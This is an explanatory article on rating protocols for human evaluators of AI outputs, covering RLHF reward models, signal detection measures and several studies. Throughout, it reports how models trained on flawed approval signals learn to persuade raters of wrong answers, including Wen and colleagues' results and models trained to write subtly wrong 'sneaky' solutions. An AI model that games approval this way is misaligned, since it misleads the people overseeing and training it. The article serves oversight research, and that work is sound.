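# Designing rating protocols that keep human evaluators of AI outputs informed rather than persuaded

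## How an AI answer can win a good rating without being right

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train them to produce more of what raters liked. A rating protocol specifies what raters see on the screen, which question they answer about it, how long they have, and what the developer does with the results.

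A rating records an opinion, and an output can earn a good opinion by being right or by looking right. Being right and looking right rarely differ on easy questions but often do on hard ones, and training then strengthens whatever the raters were responding to.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers collect human judgements of outputs from a model that can already answer questions, train a separate scoring model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the original model until its outputs score well.

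Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h. If the town is 60 km away, the car takes two hours to get there and one to come back, which makes 120 km in three hours. The model produces two outputs. One is just "40 km/h". The other is "45 km/h", with an explanation that the car covers the same distance in each direction, so the two speeds count equally and the average is their midpoint. That explanation is a justification, meaning the text that argues for an answer, as distinct from the answer itself. It reads smoothly and starts with a true statement, but equal distances don't make the two speeds count equally, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed.

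A rater typically sees the question with both outputs and marks which is better. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, that allows no tie. Some interfaces ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single output, or just a thumb up or down. Even when raters record how strongly they prefer an output, developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, with one output "chosen" and the other "rejected". If our rater is in a hurry and likes the explanation, the stored record consists of the question, the 45 km/h output as chosen and the 40 km/h output as rejected. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or a separate mark for correctness. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative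 shown, so both may be wrong.

Raters are too slow and too expensive to consult on every output that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings and takes the raters' place. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an output into one number, the score *r*. The standard version assumes that the probability of a rater choosing output A over output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

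P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If seven of ten raters chose the fluent wrong answer in the pair about the car, training on that pair alone would score the wrong answer ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the right one.

A reward model trains on a large collection of pairs and learns which features separate chosen outputs from rejected ones. If raters tend to choose explained answers over bare ones, an explanation will raise the score even on questions no rater saw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes a known case in which reward models score longer responses higher whether or not they are better. Part of the cause may be innocent, since raters reward informative answers, which tend to be longer. But raters who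 are tired or cannot assess the content may also use length as a rule of thumb, which strengthens the correlation the reward model learns.

In the last step, the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers normally add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert derives that, at the optimum, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the model began by giving the two answers about the car equally often. If β is 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose it. If the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.25, the odds of the wrong answer become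 (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the model gives it 97 per cent of the time even though three raters in ten chose the right one.

### Approval gaming

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three quantities that RLHF tends to blur: the correctness of an output, the rating a person gives it under a time limit, and the reward model's score. In practice, correctness is measured by a gold label, which is a trusted verdict reached by a slower or stronger method than ordinary rating. Training directly optimizes only the score. The score inherits the weaknesses of the ratings, which are unreliable wherever raters take shortcuts or miss subtle errors.

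Approval gaming occurs when a model exploits that shortfall and gets higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming better. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, since the arithmetic in the car example doesn't depend on intent. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it had been trained with ordinary RLHF.

A reward model's flaws are more dangerous when people share them, because they are harder to catch. The people inspecting the finished model are liable to make the same mistakes as the people whose ratings trained the reward model. Hiring more inspectors of the same kind under the same conditions does not help much. Some other flaws produce text that any reader would reject, such as barely readable summaries that score well on an automatic measure, and a developer who looks at the outputs will notice them.

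### Informing and persuading

Explanations can also help raters judge correctly. A sound explanation of the 40 km/h answer, showing two hours out and one hour back, would have helped the seven raters who went wrong. A feature of an answer informs raters if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, but merely persuades them if it raises both rates.

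Suppose that raters see bare answers and accept 70 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The developer then tries two additions, with these made-up results:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| With an addition that informs | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| With an addition that persuades | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

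Both additions raise approval of right answers by ten points, so a developer who tracked only right answers would think the additions equally good. Tracking average approval would lead the developer to choose the worse one. If half of the model's answers are right, average approval starts at 55 per cent, falls to 52.5 with the informing addition and rises to 65 with the persuading one. Training the model to maximise approval will therefore favour the persuading addition.

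The gap in percentage points is easy to read, but it has to shrink when nearly everything gets accepted. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for yes-or-no judgements, avoids this by using two measures. Discriminability, written d′, describes how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion describes how willing the judge is to accept any answer. To get d′, one converts both acceptance rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the position for wrong answers from the one for right answers. In the table, d′ is 0.78 for bare answers, 1.52 with the informing addition and 0.84 with the persuading addition, so the persuading addition mostly moved the criterion.

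In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. They kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations. Adding a plain justification raised acceptance of right answers from about 77 to 87 per cent, and of wrong answers from about 58 to 70 per cent. The criterion shifted clearly towards acceptance, but average discriminability did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra right answers accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. These judges were models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to people.

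Evidence from human studies points in the same direction, though it comes from people taking advice, not from raters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change the accuracy of their decisions.

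*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which was not a significant change. Evidence of an informing effect would require a difference between the two changes, but the test comparing them detected none. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

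Most features of an answer probably both inform and persuade evaluators. If adding a feature raised acceptance of right answers from 70 to 85 per cent and of wrong answers from 40 to 45 per cent, the gap between the two would widen by ten points, but evaluators would also accept more wrong answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Why the problem has grown

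Models have become very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Three experiments dealt with UK policy questions, and participants rated their attitude on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. AI shifted attitudes 6.0 points more than championship debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person. The increase was about 7 pence for people who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

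AI probably persuades people by making many factual claims, which bears directly on rating. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and coached debaters could match it. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, though that comparison rests on only 13 conditions and is weak evidence on its own. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

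The study is a limited guide to rating. Its models were instructed to persuade, and its participants gave opinions on policy rather than checking answers against a known truth. A rater with a source document is also better placed to check claims than a participant in a chat. The effects faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, but this does little to protect ratings because raters submit them within minutes of reading the output.

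The work that raters judge has also become harder. RLHF rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but Shah and colleagues point out that this has a limit. If a model wrote a legal contract several thousand pages long, expert lawyers would need so much time to verify that it did what the client wanted that even one careful rating would be too expensive. Where a program can check the result, as with many problems in mathematics and code, developers can train on that check instead of human ratings, and they would probably do so today for the question about the car. This leaves people with more of the questions that no program can settle. Lambert describes a similar division of labour, in which AI-generated data has taken over where models are more reliable than people, while human judgement remains essential at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing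 what is true. These are also the tasks that raters are least able to do unaided.

### Where a protocol can act

A protocol can change the conditions under which raters answer the question about the car, though it cannot make the question easier. Its designers can intervene in four places.

- What the rater sees. If the developer removes the explanation, two bare numbers remain and the rater has to do the sum. This takes longer, and it also removes the explanations that would have helped. The developer can instead add something, such as a source to check against or a note pointing out a possible flaw, or can hide which model wrote each output.
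- What the rater is asked. "Which output is better?" invites an overall impression, in which a pleasant explanation can outweigh a wrong number. "Which speed is correct?" does not, though it no longer collects the rater's view of clarity or tone.
- Who rates, and with what. A physics teacher would probably recognise the trap. So might an ordinary rater with pencil and paper and five minutes instead of one. Both cost more per rating.
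- How the developer combines the ratings. A majority vote among the ten raters returns 45 km/h by seven to three. A hundred more raters from the same pool would most likely return it again, with greater apparent certainty, because they would be making the same mistake. Giving more weight to raters who had done well on similar questions with known answers might reverse the result.

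## Measure how often raters accept convincing wrong answers

A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether a change to the protocol has helped, because a persuaded rater can feel as sure as an informed one. To test a change, the developer gathers outputs with gold labels, including a planned share that are wrong but well argued, has raters judge them under each protocol, and separately counts how many right and wrong outputs they accept.

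### Building the test set

The choice of wrong outputs matters most, because raters will catch obvious mistakes under any protocol, and every protocol will look good. A useful wrong output resembles the 45 km/h answer, where a fluent explanation leads to a false result.

The most realistic source of convincing wrong answers is the developer's own model after training on human ratings. Its wrong answers will contain whatever tricks raters rewarded, but they are slow to collect if the model is usually right.

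A faster way is to instruct a model to argue for a chosen answer, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and checked their difficulty by giving them to 90 students without AI advice. The students got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. This check is worth copying because raters who already know the answer will reject the wrong one however well the model argues for it.

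This method also lets the same question appear once with a good case for the right answer and once with a good case for the wrong one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses this pairing to measure the agent score difference, which compares a model's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. If judges end up 80 per cent sure of the true answer after hearing the case for it, and 75 per cent sure of the false answer after hearing the case for that, training the model for approval would reward it only slightly more for being right than for being wrong.

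Developers can also train a model to write subtly wrong solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a model that solved school-level maths problems in two roles. In its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that a much smaller checking model scored highly. The flaws grew subtler over successive training rounds, and contractors with a short time limit labelled fewer solutions correctly. They still labelled a fairly high share correctly, and the numbers come from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. A solution that fools a small model may not fool a person, so developers who use this method should first confirm that raters accept some of the wrong solutions.

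About half of the test outputs should be wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used that share when they asked 125 people to judge AI answers to hard science and maths exam problems. They point out that if an AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer are nearly always right too, so every way of presenting the answers appears to work.

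Raters should not know what share of the outputs is wrong. Someone who expects half of them to be wrong will probably be more suspicious than usual, and the test will then understate how often raters accept wrong answers. For the same reason, the developer should hold back the correct answers until the test is over. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five questions in turn with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the two advisers were about equally persuasive. Participants apparently could not tell from the conversations alone that an adviser was always wrong. Developers also give raters feedback on known-answer items used for training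 and monitoring, so those items need to stay out of the test.

### Four measures from one set of counts

Suppose raters judge 400 outputs, of which 200 are right and 200 are wrong, under each of two protocols. These counts are invented:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 140 | 180 |
| Right outputs rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 120 | 80 |
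| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 30% | 10% |
| Precision | 64% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, which under protocol A is 80 out of 200. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that they reject, here 60 out of 200. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, or 140 out of 220. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, or 260 out of 400.

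Raters are equally accurate under both protocols, but under B they accept 50% more wrong outputs. Their accuracy stays the same because they also accept 40 more right outputs, which offset the 40 extra wrong ones. The two effects also nearly cancelled out for the AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested.

Accuracy misleads even more when wrong outputs are rare. If raters kept the same two error rates on a set with 360 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, accuracy would be 69 per cent under A and 85 per cent under B. The more persuasive protocol would look far better because accepting an output is usually correct. The false acceptance and false rejection rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are the figures to compare across studies.

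In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's raw reasoning and participants who saw arguments for and against its answer were equally accurate, at 60.4 per cent. But the published figures imply that the first group accepted about 55 per cent of wrong answers and the second about 47 per cent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this difference could be due to chance.

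Some papers report the share of accepted answers that are wrong (one minus precision), which Palod and colleagues call false trust. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust fell from 47.3 per cent when participants saw only the answer to 43.9 per cent when they also saw an explanation in its favour, while the false acceptance rate rose from about 53 to 58 per cent. False trust fell because acceptance of right answers rose even more, from 61 to 75 per cent, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of accepted answers.

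Papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Wen and colleagues use it for the false acceptance rate. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) uses it for the share of programs passing every test that are actually wrong. For APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, people inspected a sample of passing programs and found that about 60 per cent were wrong.

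That figure is also a reason to be careful with gold labels, since programs are usually labelled right if they pass the tests. It probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the sample came from problems that a model had attempted 10,000 times, and with that many attempts some wrong programs will pass by luck. Weak tests label some wrong programs as right, but a program that fails a valid test is wrong. Weak tests therefore distort the false rejection rate but have little effect on the false acceptance rate.

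### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose a developer hopes that a new protocol will cut false acceptance from 60 to 50 per cent. By convention, the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its power) and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of judgements of wrong outputs needed under each protocol is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

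The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a normal curve for the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much individual verdicts vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference the developer wants to detect. Halving that difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, and detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent would require about 1,530 per protocol.

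The formula assumes the judgements are independent, but they aren't if several raters judge the same output, because an unusually convincing mistake will fool most of them. If *m* raters judge each output and their verdicts correlate at ρ, the developer should multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five raters per output and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and 385 judgements become 693, spread over 139 wrong outputs. Showing the same outputs under both protocols offsets some of this increase, since an unusually convincing mistake then raises the acceptance rate under both. Verdicts from the same rater also correlate, because some people accept nearly everything, so the developer should recruit many raters and give each a modest number of items.

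Raters need to judge right outputs as well as wrong ones. With 385 of each kind under two protocols, the test takes 1,540 judgements, or 77 hours at three minutes each. The workload is another reason to plan the share of wrong outputs. If the developer sampled from a model that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, raters would have to judge about 7,700 outputs per protocol to reach 385 wrong ones.

### A test before and after RLHF

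Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran this kind of test on models before and after RLHF. Their study is a good example of the method, however one interprets the result.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gold labels came from three to five people with no time limit. The 35 raters were hired through the freelance site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the question, the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

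In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs for APPS problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Their pay depended on stated confidence, from $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence down to $1 for an incorrect one.

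Wen and colleagues started with 45 recruits for question answering and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly, carelessly or dishonestly on ten practice items, so the remaining raters were probably better than average. Raters did not know which model had written an output, and none saw the same question twice. For each task, the researchers drew 200 questions on which the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. They calculated false acceptance only on the questions both models got wrong, so that a model would not seem more persuasive just because it failed on harder questions. They also added 50 questions on which only one model was right, and reweighted the verdicts to estimate how each model did overall.

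Two versions of the question-answering model were trained with RLHF, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained to predict people's earlier ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other to predict preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the outputs of two models.

The researchers had no large collection of programming ratings to imitate, so they first watched how their raters worked. The raters relied heavily on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, with no large or complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts.

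After training, the models were hardly more correct than before, but raters approved of them more:

| | Change in approval of all outputs | Rater error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward from ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
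| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues did not include the false rejection rate among their measures, so it is harder to tell whether raters had just become more willing to accept any answer. Roughly half of the question-answering outputs were right both before and after training, so if raters had accepted right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, their overall error rate would have stayed about the same. It rose by 7 points in one version and 16 in the other, which suggests that raters also got worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With about 100 wrong outputs per task, the experiment could detect the observed increases in how often raters accepted wrong answers, but it would probably have missed a ten-point change. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from ten raters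 and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the change. For both models, they used the full three minutes on questions about passages, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's wrong answers about passages came with more plausible invented evidence, better-chosen quotations and arguments that consistently supported one side. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied even more on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the problem's full tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent and failed the rater's tests.

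The researchers also trained versions of both models directly on true correctness and had raters judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. On question answering, the raters often chose "unsure" because the training had not made the arguments more polished. This suggests that the wrong answers became convincing more because of flaws in the reward than because of reinforcement learning itself.

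### The re-examination and the reply

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering models had been trained under conditions in which they could hardly have learned to answer correctly. The researchers had planned to build on the experiment, but grew suspicious when their own copies of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

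The training code appeared to be the cause. It cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and when Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, about 87 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. It could score how an argument sounded but could not check it, so the model in training could gain far more reward by arguing well than by choosing correctly.

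They then reran the Chatbot Arena version and gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole of the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, to the missing text, but their own control run does not fully support this. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as reward rose. Some of the original pattern must therefore have depended on the older model or on how the prompts were written, and they did not separate the two.

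The re-examination has other gaps. Chandna and colleagues had the resources to rerun only one of the three set-ups, although the other question-answering version also used a reward model that never saw the passage. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they doubted that it explained most of the effect. Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often raters accept wrong answers from the corrected models.

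The original authors replied in the version published in December 2025 that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision. They said they had never prompted or rewarded the models to deceive people. They also argued that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document, as in earlier experiments where the judges could not read the text.

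Chandna and colleagues had already objected that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. They also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly unfair, since an appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage isn't among them. But few readers would have noticed, and the paper presented its training as standard practice. The comparison with hurried raters is also only partly convincing, because the raters in the study had the passage on the screen and could at least search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not.

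The human measurements are still valid. Raters who did not know which model they were judging, and who had the passage or a way to run the program, accepted many more wrong outputs after the model was trained than before. So a model can learn to convince people by training against a reward that barely tracks the truth, without anyone instructing it to deceive. But these numbers don't show that RLHF as companies practise it has the same effect, because a competent developer would normally give the reward model the material that the question is about. The 24-point rise is better read as a result for nearly blind supervision than as a forecast for a typical product.

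Human raters can come close to that condition themselves, because reading a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes and the raters in this experiment had three minutes.

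## Rate the answer apart from its justification

The most direct way to keep an argument from deciding a rating is to hide it, or to show it only after the rater has given a verdict. This also removes good arguments for correct answers, which can hurt accuracy more than removing misleading arguments helps when raters have no other way to judge the answer.

### Three ways to separate them

In answer-only rating, raters see only the question and the model's final answer. The developer has the model write its answer in a marked field, software removes the rest, and the rater decides whether an answer such as "45 km/h" is correct. If ten outputs contain only two different answers, raters have just two answers to judge. The developer bases the training reward on the rater's verdict, so outputs with the same answer get the same reward, however persuasive their explanations are. Developers should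 also give the reward model only the question and the answer, or it may learn to reward the style of explanation that tends to accompany accepted answers.

Staged rating shows the full output a piece at a time and records a judgment at each step:

1. The rater reads the question, gives their own answer and says how confident they are, or says that they cannot tell.
2. Software reveals the model's answer, and the rater accepts or rejects it.
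3. Software reveals the justification, and the rater keeps or changes the verdict.

The developer should normally train on the verdict from step 2, because no argument has influenced it. The changes at step 3 show how the justification affected the verdict. On items with gold labels, the developer can count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. If corrections clearly outnumber new mistakes on some kind of question, the step 3 verdict is better for those questions. But training on that verdict rewards persuasive arguments again, so the developer would have to repeat the count as the model changes.

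Researchers who study AI advice already use similar procedures. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then made a second prediction and confidence rating. They also had to identify the features the explanation highlighted, to check that they had read it.

In two-group rating, some raters judge bare answers and others judge arguments. The developer asks the second group whether each step follows and whether the explanation is clear. Both ratings can feed training, but adding them together would let a brilliant argument make up for a wrong answer. One way to prevent this is to set the reward at

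c × (1 + λq)

where c is 1 if the answer raters accepted the answer and 0 if they rejected it, q is the argument raters' score from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the argument matters. A rejected answer then earns nothing, however good its argument. This design needs at least two raters per output.

### What people lose when the explanation goes

The best evidence on removing explanations comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data. Each of the 308 US participants answered eight factual questions with help from a supposed AI system called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources, and every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Participants could open the links, but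 the researchers asked them not to search the web and never told them whether an answer was right. Participants submitted their own answers instead of rating Theta's, so agreement with Theta stands in for acceptance.

To find questions that people tend to get wrong, the researchers wrote 32 questions with two possible answers each, had 50 people answer them without help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about half). For each question, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote one explanation for the right answer and another for the wrong answer.

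| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 58 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 64 seconds |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 79 seconds |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 82 seconds |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. Without sources, the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, so it informed people slightly, in the sense that it increased the gap. With sources to check, the explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right ones by 6.5, so on balance it persuaded. Neither pattern is firm, because a difference between two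 cells of 308 answers has a margin of error of six or seven points, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the explanation's effects on agreement with right and with wrong answers.

A developer can still use the figures to see what the trade looks like. Suppose that a share w of the model's answers is wrong, and that accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a right one. Removing the explanation lowers acceptance of wrong answers by F points and of right answers by R points, so it pays if

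w × k × F > (1 − w) × R

Without sources, F is 4.6 and R is 11.0. If the two errors are equally harmful, removing the explanation helps only when more than about 70 per cent (11.0/15.6) of the answers are wrong. With sources, the threshold falls to about 43 per cent. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the thresholds are about 44 per cent without sources and 20 per cent with them. All these thresholds are rough, given the margins of error. If explanations really raised both acceptance rates equally, the threshold for equally harmful errors would be 50 per cent with or without sources.

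This calculation treats each verdict as a final decision, but ratings used for training have two further effects. First, without sources, people favoured the wrong answers whether or not they saw an explanation, so training on either set of ratings would push a model towards wrong answers. Hiding the explanation does not give raters the knowledge they lack. Second, training can make a model's explanations more convincing, but not a bare "yes". GPT-4o had not been trained on these participants' ratings. Explanations optimised for their approval might raise false acceptance by much more than 4.6 points, and Wen and colleagues saw it rise by 18 to 24 points after training on flawed rewards. This risk is probably the best reason to hide justifications, and a test on a fixed set of outputs would not measure it.

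Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses gave an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 out of 7 and wrong answers scored 5.51. The rating did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so adding it to the reward would have raised the reward for both by about the same amount. With sources, the scores were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. In two-group rating, a separate group told to check each step might do better than people who were also trying to answer the question, but Kim and colleagues did not test that. Asking raters how sure they were would not have exposed the problem either, since the explanation raised average confidence on wrong answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7.

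Some explanations did help people reject a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then put the country's population at 213 million out of a continental total of 430 million, which is just under half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3 per cent with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways too. Raters who see only the answer miss this clue, but training on approval would also tend to remove it, because contradictory explanations get less approval.

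### Reasoning traces, summaries and one-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of justification in their study of exam problems. They recruited people who had finished high school, and so could follow the arguments but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person in the five groups of 25 judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of justification: an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, the long reasoning trace the model had produced before answering, a summary of that trace, or arguments for and against the answer.

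| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

(Other figures in the same paper imply rates that differ from these by up to a point and a half.)

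Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates they report do not support this. Compared with the answer alone, every kind of text widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones. The trace widened it as much as arguments on both sides did, without raising acceptance of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also say that only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary did too.

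The sample is too small to establish the opposite conclusion. Each false acceptance rate is based on about 100 verdicts, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the largest difference in the table is 11 points. The study would have needed about 315 verdicts on wrong answers in each group, three times as many as it had, to reliably detect a true difference of 11 points. The trace's 14.6-point effect on right answers only just exceeds its margin of error, which doesn't account for several verdicts coming from the same person.

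The study's results do match those of Kim and colleagues on what raters lose when a one-sided explanation is removed. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the threshold in this study is about 78 per cent wrong answers.

How well a rater can judge a bare answer depends on whether they can solve the problem. Before showing the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. With the answer alone, people who said they knew the solution judged 80.0 per cent of answers correctly, while those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7 per cent correctly, no better than guessing. With a reasoning trace, the latter group reached 58.9 per cent. These subgroups are small and self-reported, but the pattern is plausible. A physics teacher can judge the 45 km/h answer almost as well without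 its explanation, but someone who cannot do the sum would have no basis for judging it.

### Neutral wording is not a substitute

An experiment by Marusich and colleagues counts against keeping explanations and removing only their persuasive language. They had GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, a mildly persuasive and an extremely persuasive style, and compared all three with the prediction alone. Each version went to 80 people, who each made 20 decisions. The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance: more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, lower their accuracy and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

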